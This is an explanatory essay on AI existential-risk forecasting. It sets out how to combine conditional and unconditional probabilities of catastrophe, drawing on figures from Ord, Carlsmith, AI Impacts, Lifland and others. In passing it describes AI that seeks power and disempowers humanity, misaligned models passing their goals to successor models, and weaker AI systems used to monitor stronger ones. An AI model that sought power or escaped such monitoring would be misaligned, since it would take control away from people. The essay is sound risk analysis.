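Ord based his figure for arrival on surveys in which AI experts and the public both answer about 50%, and he said that anyone with a wildly different number has to explain why. The one in five relied more on his own judgement. The people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and weren't very hopeful, so he saw little reason to put the chance of success above 80%. He thought an AI that went badly wrong might keep people around because they are interesting, but he would still count that as an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost control of its future.

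Since then, Ord has come to expect transformative AI much sooner. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), he gave a median date of 2038. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from about three years away, by which time he thinks arrival is 10% likely, to more than 100 years away, by which time he thinks it is 90% likely. In the transcript, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 20%.

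He didn't give a new probability of catastrophe in that interview, so the table keeps the one in five and updates only his dates. The last column is the chance that transformative AI arrives by the date shown and causes an existential catastrophe then or later.

| Arrival by | Chance of arrival | Chance × one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 2% |
| 2031 | 20% | 4% |
| 2038 | 50% | 10% |
| About 2126 | 90% | 18% |

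In 2020, Ord put the chance that the AI would arrive within a century at 50%. Multiplied by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, that gives 10%. With his new dates, the product reaches 10% by 2038. Over a full century it is about 18%, or a little less if his 90% date is well beyond 100 years away. Earlier dates alone could not raise it above 20%, because that is the product when arrival is certain.

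The 18% isn't Ord's estimate, and he may have changed his mind about the one in five. If he now thinks arrival is 90% likely, a conditional figure of about one in nine would keep his total at one in ten. Some of what he says in 2026 suggests a lower conditional figure. He thinks gradual improvement with people still involved looks somewhat safer than the older scenario, in which a program rewrites itself into a superintelligence before anyone can step in. He also calls it a gift that current models do much of their reasoning in English that people can read. But he worries that AI will speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and that a misaligned model could pass its goals on to the models it helps to build.

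The threshold has changed too. AI that could take over the world is arguably more capable than AI that outperforms people at almost every task, and the conditional figure usually rises with the level of capability assumed. The 18% is therefore only a rough guide to how much the dates matter.

### Joseph Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the risk by 2070 into six steps. The paper considers AI that can outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. This AI also makes and carries out plans, and it models the world well enough to predict what power would let it do.

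Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying all six probabilities gives an overall probability of 5.1%. In the table, the third column is the product of the probabilities down to that row, and the last column is 5.1% divided by that product.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | This step and all earlier ones | Risk of catastrophe given those steps |
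|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
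| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Every number in the last column is a conditional probability of catastrophe derived from the same beliefs. Someone could quote 7.9% to make Carlsmith sound relaxed or 38% to make him sound alarmed, and either figure would be correct as long as they stated the condition.

None of these is exactly P(C | T), because no step consists of someone building the AI. Step 1 requires only that building it be feasible, so the 7.9% covers some futures in which people could build the AI but decide not to. Step 2 gets closer, but a treaty against building the AI might hold even when the incentives to break it are strong. Step 4 is the first step that requires the AI to exist.

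The chain does limit the conditional figure, though. Nobody can build an AI that isn't feasible, so the chance that someone builds it by 2070 is at most 65%, and the conditional figure is at least 7.9%. Step 4 can only happen if someone has built it, so the chance that someone builds it is at least 13.5%, and the conditional figure is at most 38%.

Within that range, 9.9% seems the most sensible choice. It is exactly right if someone builds the AI whenever the first two steps happen and never otherwise. If a ban stopped the AI from being built in a fifth of the futures where both steps happen, the chance of arrival would be 41.6%, and the conditional figure would rise to about 12% because the same 5.1% would be divided by a smaller chance of arrival.

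The choice matters when comparing Carlsmith's estimate with others. The Future Fund's 15% for losing control of AGI, given AGI by 2070, is three times his total but only about one and a half times the 9.9%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the deadlines, because Carlsmith's catastrophe has to happen by 2070, while the Future Fund's deadline applied only to the arrival of AGI.

In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Ord complains about the same gap between feasibility and building. He thinks many forecasters predict when advanced AI *could* exist if nothing got in the way, but most people need to know when it *will* exist. If a moratorium stopped the technology, these forecasters could say they hadn't been wrong. Ord thinks there is a credible case for at least a 10% chance that transformative AI fails to arrive by 2040 because people choose not to build it.

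Multiplying the chance that the AI could be built by a risk figure that assumes it exists gives too high a total. For example, a 65% chance of feasibility times 9.9% gives 6.4% instead of the correct 5.1%, because this leaves out the chance that the incentives to build the AI are too weak.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%. If he kept the same chain, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the last four steps, because his earlier figures for those four multiply to only 9.9%, even if the first two steps are certain. Fast progress in AI and a higher chance of arrival therefore can't fully explain the increase.

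### One survey with two arrival dates

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a mean of 9% for an extremely bad long-run outcome on the assumption that HLMI exists. To turn this into an unconditional figure for AI that arrives by 2100, one also needs the chance of arrival by then. AI Impacts asked about arrival in two ways, once for HLMI, which covers every task, and once for *full automation of labor*, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts:

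| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 |

On these numbers, HLMI is more than 50% likely by 2100, so multiplying by 9% gives a total between 4.5% and 9%. Full automation is between 10% and 50% likely by 2100, so the same 9% gives a total between 0.9% and 4.5%. Linear interpolation between the two dates for full automation puts its probability at about 42%, for a total of about 3.8%.

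The HLMI dates are the natural match because the question about long-run outcomes mentioned HLMI. But the other dates are hard to dismiss. The two achievements are nearly the same, yet their forecast dates are about 70 years apart, so at least one of the forecasts must be far from what the researchers would believe on reflection.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. One possible cause is that, before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons and two other occupations, and told respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well have led people to choose later dates. The HLMI date also depends on the question's wording. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability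 of HLMI by a given year, and their 50% point was 34 years away.

The HLMI dates also have a condition of their own. For that question only, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A total that covers all futures has to put the disrupted ones back. Suppose HLMI is 75% likely by 2100 without a disruption and 25% likely with one, and that a disruption, such as a world war, is 20% likely. The chance of arrival is then:

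0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

At a conditional figure of 9%, this lowers the total from 6.75% to 5.85%. The correction is small here, but it would be larger for someone who thought such a disruption was likely. Both arrival questions were also about feasibility, not adoption, so the answers are partly forecasts of what could be built, like Carlsmith's first step.

The periods don't quite match either. Respondents gave the 9% estimate for HLMI that exists "at some point", with no deadline. Using it for HLMI that arrives by 2100 assumes that such HLMI is exactly as dangerous as HLMI that arrives later. The total also includes catastrophes that happen after 2100.

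Using the chance that HLMI ever arrives, with no deadline, would fix this mismatch, but that number can't be taken from the combined forecast. Grace and colleagues made the forecast by fitting a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. A gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so even someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive gets a curve on which it is certain to arrive. The curves may still be a fair summary for dates in this century, but they contain no information about the chance that HLMI never arrives.

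Replacing the three-year-old survey's dates with newer ones from another source combines answers from different people, who may also have been forecasting different events. In 2026, for instance, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Multiplying 9% by that chance yields 7.2%, but the panel's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI.

### Why medians from a group can't be multiplied

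Even if the same people answer both questions, multiplying the group's typical answers may not give its typical unconditional figure. Ana, Ben and Chloe are invented forecasters who each give a chance of arrival and a conditional figure. The residual risk is zero, so each person's unconditional figure is the product of the two.

| | Chance of arrival | Conditional figure | Unconditional figure |
|---|---|---|---|
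| Ana | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Chloe | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Mean | 50% | 47.3% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the median conditional figure by the median chance of arrival gives 25%, but the median unconditional figure is 9%. Multiplying the means also gives too high a result, 23.7%, which is about twice the mean unconditional figure of 11.9%.

It goes wrong because the people who most expect the AI are the least afraid of it. Ana's high chance of arrival goes with a tiny conditional figure, and Chloe's high conditional figure goes with a small chance of arrival. Multiplying the averages ignores this, as if each person's fear had nothing to do with their expectations. For means, the exact relation is:

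mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

The *covariance* measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together. Each person's answer to each question is some distance above or below the mean for that question, and the covariance is the average product of the two distances. Here it is −11.7 percentage points, which equals the gap between 23.7% and 11.9% before those figures are rounded.

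If Ana and Chloe swap conditional figures, the unconditional figures become 81% for Ana, 25% for Ben and 0.2% for Chloe. Their mean rises to 35.4% and their median to 25%. The swap doesn't change the set of answers to either question, so each question's mean and median stay the same. Someone who sees only those summaries can't tell whether the group's mean risk is 12% or 35%.

Among the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey, people who expected AGI sooner tended weakly to give higher risk estimates. In a group like that, multiplying the means would probably give too low a total. It would probably give too high a total in a group with many people like Chloe, who think superhuman AI is far-fetched but would be terrifying.

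Working backwards from an unconditional figure to a conditional one is just as risky. In the original table, dividing the mean unconditional figure (11.9%) by the mean chance of arrival (50%) gives 23.9%, about half the 47.3% mean of the conditional figures people gave. The 23.9% is also an average of those figures, but it weights each person by the chance of arrival they gave, so Ana counts nine times as much as Chloe. The plain mean is better for describing how worried people say they would be if the AI existed, and the weighted mean is better when the conditional figure has to fit the group's average forecast.

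The remedy is to multiply before averaging. For the AI Impacts survey, somebody could use the public responses to estimate each person's chance of HLMI by 2100, multiply it by that person's own answer about an extremely bad outcome, and then report the median or mean of the products. This would work only for people who answered both questions, at most 1,714 of them, because that is how many gave dates for HLMI. Ord didn't need to do this because he multiplied two estimates of his own, the 50% and the one in five, though the 50% came partly from surveys.

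A single forecaster can make the same mistake while weighing two theories. Suppose Dev thinks Ana and Chloe are equally likely to be right. Ana thinks the AI is easy to build and easy to control, while Chloe thinks it is hard to build and hard to control. The chance of arrival averages 50% and the danger averages 46%, and multiplying them gives a total of 23%. The correct total is 5.4%, the average of 1.8% under Ana's theory and 9% under Chloe's. Dev's conditional figure should therefore be 10.8%, not 46%, because the AI's arrival would be strong evidence for Ana's theory, under which the AI is nearly harmless.

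### When the residual risk can be ignored

Multiplying P(C | T) by P(T) leaves out P(not T) × P(C | not T), the chance that transformative AI is not built and AI causes a catastrophe anyway. The product can therefore understate the unconditional figure but never overstate it. For Ord's one in ten and Carlsmith's 5.1%, this term is zero by definition, because both figures cover only catastrophes caused by the advanced AI they describe. A figure for catastrophes from AI of any kind needs to include it.

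How much difference it makes depends on the odds against arrival as well as on the residual risk itself. As a fraction of the product, the missing part is:

[P(not T) / P(T)] × [P(C | not T) / P(C | T)]

Say an error of up to a tenth of the product is acceptable, which is generous given how rough the inputs are. With a conditional figure of 20%, the residual risk can be ignored if it is no higher than this:

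| Chance of arrival | Highest residual risk that can be ignored |
|---|---|
| 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

Someone who thinks transformative AI is 90% likely can ignore almost any plausible residual risk (the risk of AI catastrophe without it), but at 10% even a residual risk of half a percent matters, because it applies to nine tenths of the futures they are considering. Multiplying 10% by a conditional risk of 20% gives 2%, and a residual risk of 1% would add another 0.9 points.

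The AI experts who answered the follow-up to the 2022 Persuasion Tournament were closer to the second case. They gave AGI by 2070 only a 20% chance. Multiplying that chance by the risk of extinction given AGI by that date would leave out about two fifths of the extinction risk they saw from AI by 2100.

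## When the danger depends on the date of arrival

Combining Ord's newer arrival dates with his old one-in-five estimate assumes that transformative AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Many forecasters think AI built in 2028 would be more dangerous than AI built in 2060, and a few think the opposite. For both groups, the conditional probability P(C | T) is an average over possible arrival dates, so it changes when their expected dates change.

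To allow for this, divide the future into periods. T₁ means that transformative AI arrives in the first period, T₂ that it arrives in the second, and so on. The law of total probability becomes:

P(C) = P(T₁) × P(C | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(C | T₂) + … + P(not T) × P(C | not T)

To get the conditional figure, leave out the last term and divide the rest by the chance of arrival:

P(C | T) = [P(T₁) × P(C | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(C | T₂) + …] / P(T)

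An invented forecaster gives these numbers, counting any AI catastrophe that follows, however late:

| Arrival | Chance | Risk if it arrives then | Chance × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 2031–40 | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| 2041–2100 | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Not by 2100 | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |

The last column adds up to an unconditional probability of 18.7%. Its first three rows add up to 18.5%, and dividing that by the 85% chance of arrival gives a conditional probability of 21.8%.

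Suppose AI progresses faster than she expected, and she changes the four chances to 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%. Her estimate of how dangerous AI would be at each date stays the same. Her total rises to 22.8% and her conditional figure to 24.7%. If she had updated only the chance of arrival and kept the old conditional figure, her total would have risen to 0.92 × 21.8% + 0.08 × 1%, or 20.1%. That rise would have been only about a third of the actual increase. The rest comes from arrival shifting toward the more dangerous years.

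Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier arrival dates. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported that one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. An older conditional estimate may therefore be outdated even if its author still thinks AI would be just as dangerous at any given date.

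The passage of time can also lower the figure. If 2030 ends without transformative AI and our first forecaster keeps her original beliefs about the later periods, her conditional figure falls from 21.8% to 16% and her total from 18.7% to 12.5%. Both fall because the most dangerous period is over, not because anyone has made AI safer.

### Why early arrival might be more dangerous

The simplest argument for expecting more danger from an early arrival is that people would have less time to prepare. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says that delaying superintelligence would give society longer to solve the problems it brings. Hiring more researchers doesn't fully make up for lost years because, as *Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023) observes, research is quite serial, with results building on previous results. The post also cites an estimate that the technical AI safety field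 was growing by 28% a year. If that continued, the field would be about seven times as large in 2035 as in 2027. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good safety team that had years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company.

The extra years would help less if researchers spent them studying the wrong kind of system. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* presents the argument that AI in ten years may be as unexpected as large language models were ten years earlier. In that case, only safety work from the last few years before AGI would count, whether AGI is five or fifteen years away.

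Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a related idea mathematically. In the simplest version, the probability of catastrophe falls steadily as safety work advances. If the risk started at 30% and each year's work removed a tenth of the remaining risk, it would be about 18% after five years and 10% after ten. In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system. Bostrom assumes that progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. On these assumptions, a short pause between building AGI and deploying it could reduce the risk more than an equally long delay before AGI is built. Two forecasters who agree on the arrival date could therefore disagree widely about the risk because only one expects developers to pause.

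Early arrival may also mean a faster *takeoff*, the transition from AI that is merely very useful to AI that can do everything people can, or far more. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the distance between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The unit is *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. There are two reasons why this distance would be shorter, or quicker to cross, if AGI is easy to build:

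- If AGI needs only 100 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, a developer who has already passed the 20% mark must be less than a factor of 100 away.
- Developers would still be using a small share of the world's AI chips for their largest training run, so they could go much of the way just by taking a bigger share.

The median simulation in Davidson's model takes about three years to get from 20% to 100%.

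Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains why a fast takeoff would make it harder to stay in control. The most promising safeguards use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones. If capabilities jump, the trusted systems may be too weak for this. Ord told 80,000 Hours that compressing five years of progress into one might also eliminate warning shots, the smaller accidents that lead people to regulate a technology.

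A slow takeoff is dangerous in that it gives rivals more time to race. For this reason, one reader of the 2023 post considers a late arrival followed by a fast takeoff the safest combination. Another replies that a slow takeoff would give everyone clearer evidence of the risks, which might make them less eager to rush. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the evidence comes early enough for governments to act on it.

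### Why early arrival might be less dangerous

Chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year. If AGI comes late, its developers may have a large stock of computing power with which to improve it or run many copies. People call this a *compute overhang*. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* describes a hypothetical in which large language models first appeared when the hardware of the 2030s was already available. Improvements that actually took many years could then have come within about three.

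This seems to contradict Davidson's view that *early* AGI leads to a faster takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also links early arrival to fast takeoff, but it reports that Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, partly because so much computing power would have accumulated by the time of a late arrival.

The two claims are compatible if one is evidential and the other causal. Early arrival of AGI is evidence that it was easy to build, and Davidson's reasoning then implies a fast takeoff. But if a treaty delays AGI for ten years, AGI is no harder to build, and chips have improved in the meantime. So the risk given late arrival can be low even though *making* AI arrive late would reduce risk much less. In the four-period example, the risk is 30% for arrival by 2030 and 10% for arrival after 2040, but a treaty delaying AI from the first period to the third would not necessarily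 remove 20 percentage points of risk.

A treaty could deal with some of the overhang. Ord accepts that a moratorium might let computing power accumulate, but suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

Another argument concerns who builds the AI. In 2023, *Are short timelines actually bad?* argued that the leading companies took safety unusually seriously and that China was likely to become a stronger competitor over time. Commenters doubted both points. One said that many safety-conscious employees had left OpenAI because of its attitude to safety. Another thought China mattered when comparing AGI soon with AGI in 30 years, but not with AGI in 10 years, because American companies were at the time several years ahead of China and much closer to one another.

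Early AI would also be more likely to resemble systems that researchers already understand. Forethought suggests that today's methods may be unusually safe, since models learn a lot about human values from human writing before developers train them to act on those values. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games would be much harder to teach human goals. Even so, Forethought thinks the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if AI arrives later, because there would be more safety researchers, more accumulated knowledge and a slower takeoff.

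Finally, the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the longer the world is exposed to weaker but still dangerous AI. Both Bostrom and Forethought mention AI-assisted bioweapons and wars. If such a catastrophe happens first and nobody then builds transformative AI, it belongs in the last term of the formula, the residual risk. A forecaster who shifts the arrival dates later should therefore consider whether to raise that term too.

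### Estimates for different dates

Few forecasters have published separate risk estimates for different arrival dates. In 2022 Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, asked readers of two online forums how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. He also gave his own answers, along with rough chances of arrival. About 40 people answered each question.

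| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance | Lifland's risk | Median risk among readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 87% |
| 2025–30 | 8% | 60% | 75% |
| 2030–40 | 28% | 55% | 65% |
| 2040–60 | 25% | 50% | 46% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 34% |

The risks in both columns fall as the arrival date gets later, but the readers' estimates fall much faster. Only two readers gave a higher risk for arrival after 2060 than for the earliest period they answered about. The readers were a self-selected and unusually worried group, and at least one voted twice, so the size of their estimates is weak evidence of wider opinion. The change across dates is more interesting, because the same people judged several dates.

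Lifland thought the date had only a moderate effect, and he explained why by describing three ways humanity could succeed. In the first, making AI safe is easy, and extra time hardly matters. In the second, researchers succeed mainly through hard technical work, and extra time helps most. In the third, governments also help to slow AI development. He wasn't sure whether later arrival would make that easier, since by then the leading developers might care less about safety.

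Multiplying each of his five chances by its risk and adding the results gives a total risk of about 50%. The chances add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for AGI never arriving unless "after 2060" includes never. In that case, the calculation also applies the 45% risk to futures without AGI.

Combining the readers' median risks with Lifland's arrival probabilities also gives a total of about 49%. But changing the arrival dates could affect the two totals very differently. Lifland's 2022 probabilities put the median arrival date around 2050, and by January 2026 he had moved it to about the start of 2035. If he kept his 2022 risks, putting half of the probability before 2035 and half after would give a total between 50% and 58%, however the dates are spread within each half. The readers' risks would give between 50% and 70%. Lifland may also have changed his risks, and he may not have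 used the same definition of AGI both times.

Samotsvety (2022) published only one risk estimate tied to an arrival date. Eleven of its forecasters gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Samotsvety also estimated a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by then. Dividing 25% by 73% gives a 34% chance of takeover by 2100 if AGI arrives by then. The difference between the two risks could easily come from the 38% covering every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, with no deadline for the catastrophe, rather than from the 34% including arrivals after 2070. The forecasters' individual estimates of the risk given AGI by 2070 differed far more than these two figures, ranging from 4% to 98%.

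Forethought's more recent estimates show that a risk can fall and then rise again. Two contributors, Mia and Will, considered full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming that AI itself doesn't take over, each estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Mia multiplies the chance that a country gains a decisive lead by the chance that so few people then take control.

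| AI research automated by the end of | Through a US lead | Through a Chinese lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% × 22% = 18.7% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 23.7% |
| 2035 | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 35% × 7% = 2.5% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 27.5% |

Mia's final figures differ slightly, at 24%, 20% and 25%. The danger of an American coup falls as takeoff slows and institutions prepare, but the danger from a Chinese lead grows. Will's figures follow a similar pattern, at about 20%, 14% and 20%. Both rate 2045 as the most dangerous of the three dates once they include other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics.

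A permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe under many definitions. Anyone who includes it can't assume that the total risk falls steadily the later transformative AI arrives. The total would also have to include the risk of AI takeover, for which Forethought gives no numbers. The estimates are also fragile. Mia and Will compared arrival dates by how good they expected the future to be without an AI takeover, and warned that a different date might have come out best if they had done the exercise on another day.

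### Comparing people who expect different dates

In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, respondents who expected AGI later tended to give slightly lower estimates of existential risk. The correlation between the year by which they thought AGI 50% likely and their risk estimate was −0.25. Differences in dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true correlation could be zero.

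Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that these people think early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. Each of them gave one overall risk, based on their own dates. Three invented respondents show how misleading this can be:

| | Expected arrival | Risk if 2030 | Risk if 2035 | Risk if 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2030 | **40%** | 45% | 50% |
| Finn | 2035 | 20% | **25%** | 30% |
| Gita | 2040 | 5% | 10% | **15%** |

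A survey like the one in February would record only the bold figures, where the risk falls from 40% to 15% as the expected date gets later. Yet each of the three believes that later arrival is *more* dangerous, by one point a year. The bold figures fall for another reason. Perhaps Eva thinks AI can improve itself very quickly, which makes her both expect it soon and doubt that anyone could control it.

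The wording of the survey could also produce a negative correlation. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment *before 2100*, without being told to assume AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 thinks it more likely to arrive by 2100 than someone who expects it in 2045, and allows more time for it to do harm before then. They would give a higher answer even if they thought AGI equally dangerous at every date. Finding out how one person's risk estimate changes with the date requires asking that person about several dates, as Lifland did.

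### Harm that comes after the deadline

AI built shortly before a forecast's deadline may cause a catastrophe after it. Alexander has estimated part of this lag, the time from AGI to the *point of no return*, which he defines as the moment when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 25% chance that this point comes less than 3 years after AGI, a 50% chance that it comes within 10 years and a 75% chance that it comes within 50. By these estimates, if AGI arrived in 2097, the chance of passing that point by 2100 would be only about 25%, and a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 would miss most of the danger from AI takeover.

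One reason for a lag is that intelligence doesn't immediately bring experience. Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks practical knowledge and other people's trust. He thinks matching senior staff could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

Suppose that every catastrophe in the four-period example comes exactly ten years after transformative AI arrives. With the original chances, there is a 16.5% chance (10.5% + 6%) that AI arrives by 2040 and eventually causes a catastrophe. But only AI that arrives by 2030 can cause one by 2040, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 is 10.5%, ignoring catastrophes without transformative AI. Given arrival by 2040, the risk is 25% if the catastrophe can come at any time and 16% if it must also come by 2040. Requiring the catastrophe to come by 2100 removes only about 0.3 percentage points from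 the 18.7% total, if arrivals between 2041 and 2100 are evenly spread.

Setting a deadline for the catastrophe also makes its probability depend on when AI arrives, even if the danger doesn't. Suppose the risk is 20% whenever AI arrives, and any catastrophe follows after the same ten-year lag. Raising the chance of arrival by 2030 from 35% to 55% then raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 from 7% to 11%. Estimates conditional on "AGI by 2070" avoid this problem if the deadline applies only to AGI's arrival and a catastrophe at any time counts.

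AI's arrival date also matters when judging a pause in AI development. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger, this would cut his 20% p(doom) to 12%. He lowers it by only a few points, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower his figure. Delay can lower a forecast that has a deadline. A 30-year pause that moved AI's arrival from 2085 to 2115 would remove that AI from a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, even if it were just as dangerous when it arrived.

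## What is lost when the two are treated as the same

Even people who try to separate conditional and unconditional figures sometimes mix them up. Michael Aird (2020), then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, compiled a public spreadsheet of existential risk estimates, with a main sheet mostly for unconditional figures and a separate sheet for conditional ones. Ord's numbers are placed correctly, with his one in ten for unaligned AI on the main sheet and his one in five, which assumes that something more intelligent than humanity exists, on the conditional sheet. But in the May 2020 version, two answers to almost the same survey question are on different sheets. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is on the conditional sheet, while the 5% from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers is on the main one.

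The 5% is also a conditional probability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full question, which begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist."

Aird misfiled the 5% estimate because its source, the published paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports the result without mentioning the assumption. AI Impacts also left the assumption out of its summary, which put the median researcher's probability of an "extremely bad" result at 5%. Aird had read the 2017 paper but not Müller and Bostrom's, and took their question from a review by Beard and colleagues. The review included the question's opening sentence, so Aird filed Müller and Bostrom's survey correctly. Aird did warn that it is often hard to tell which conditions an estimate assumes, and kept that warning in the May 2023 version.

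Treating the two as the same distorts comparisons. The main sheet lists 5% for the researchers and 10% for Ord, so Ord looks twice as worried as a typical researcher. But Ord's 10%, unlike the researchers' 5%, is already reduced to account for a one in two chance that the AI doesn't arrive this century. If the AI is assumed to exist in both cases, Ord's figure is 20%, four times theirs. Without that assumption, the researchers' 5% becomes roughly 2.5% for HLMI that arrives by 2061, because the 2016 respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years.

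A clause stating the condition is enough to prevent readers from confusing the two probabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that 38% of researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, "conditional on the development of AI that can outperform humans on all tasks". Elsewhere they write, without a condition, that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction. Omitting the condition there is defensible, because AI Impacts also asked an unconditional question in almost those words, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. But that question also covered permanent disempowerment, so "extinction" is too narrow.

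### Two ways to reach 9%

Hugo and Iris are invented forecasters who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 9%. Hugo thinks transformative AI is 90% likely to arrive and 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. Iris thinks it is 10% likely to arrive and 90% likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. Neither sees any risk if it doesn't arrive.

| | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional figure | 9% | 9% |
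| The same, if the chance of arrival falls by 5 points | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, if the conditional figure falls by 5 points | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| The same, once someone has built the AI | 10% | 90% |

Comparing only their overall probabilities of catastrophe would hide the disagreement between Hugo and Iris. By Hugo's estimates, a small improvement in safety would reduce the risk far more than a small reduction in the chance that transformative AI arrives. By Iris's estimates, the reverse is true. If the two improvements cost the same, Hugo should spend his money on safety and Iris should spend hers on making arrival less likely. They would also react very differently to an announcement that a company had built transformative AI.

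Conversely, people with very different totals can agree about one of the factors. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the sources of such a disagreement in a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2023, the study brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

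The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study counted extinction as an existential catastrophe, along with any collapse of population or world output lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
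|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.12%, and the concerned group puts it at 20%. Both groups think powerful AI will probably arrive this century, so doubt about its arrival can't explain the gap. "Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of arrival gives the risk if powerful AI is built, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The ratio between them is still about 170 to 1.

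The sceptics' median probability that people develop powerful AI by 2100 but don't deploy it widely was about 20%, against 4% for the concerned group. If only widely deployed AI counts, the sceptics' probability of its arrival falls to about 70% and the concerned group's to about 84%. The sceptics' probability of catastrophe given that such AI arrives is still under 0.2%.

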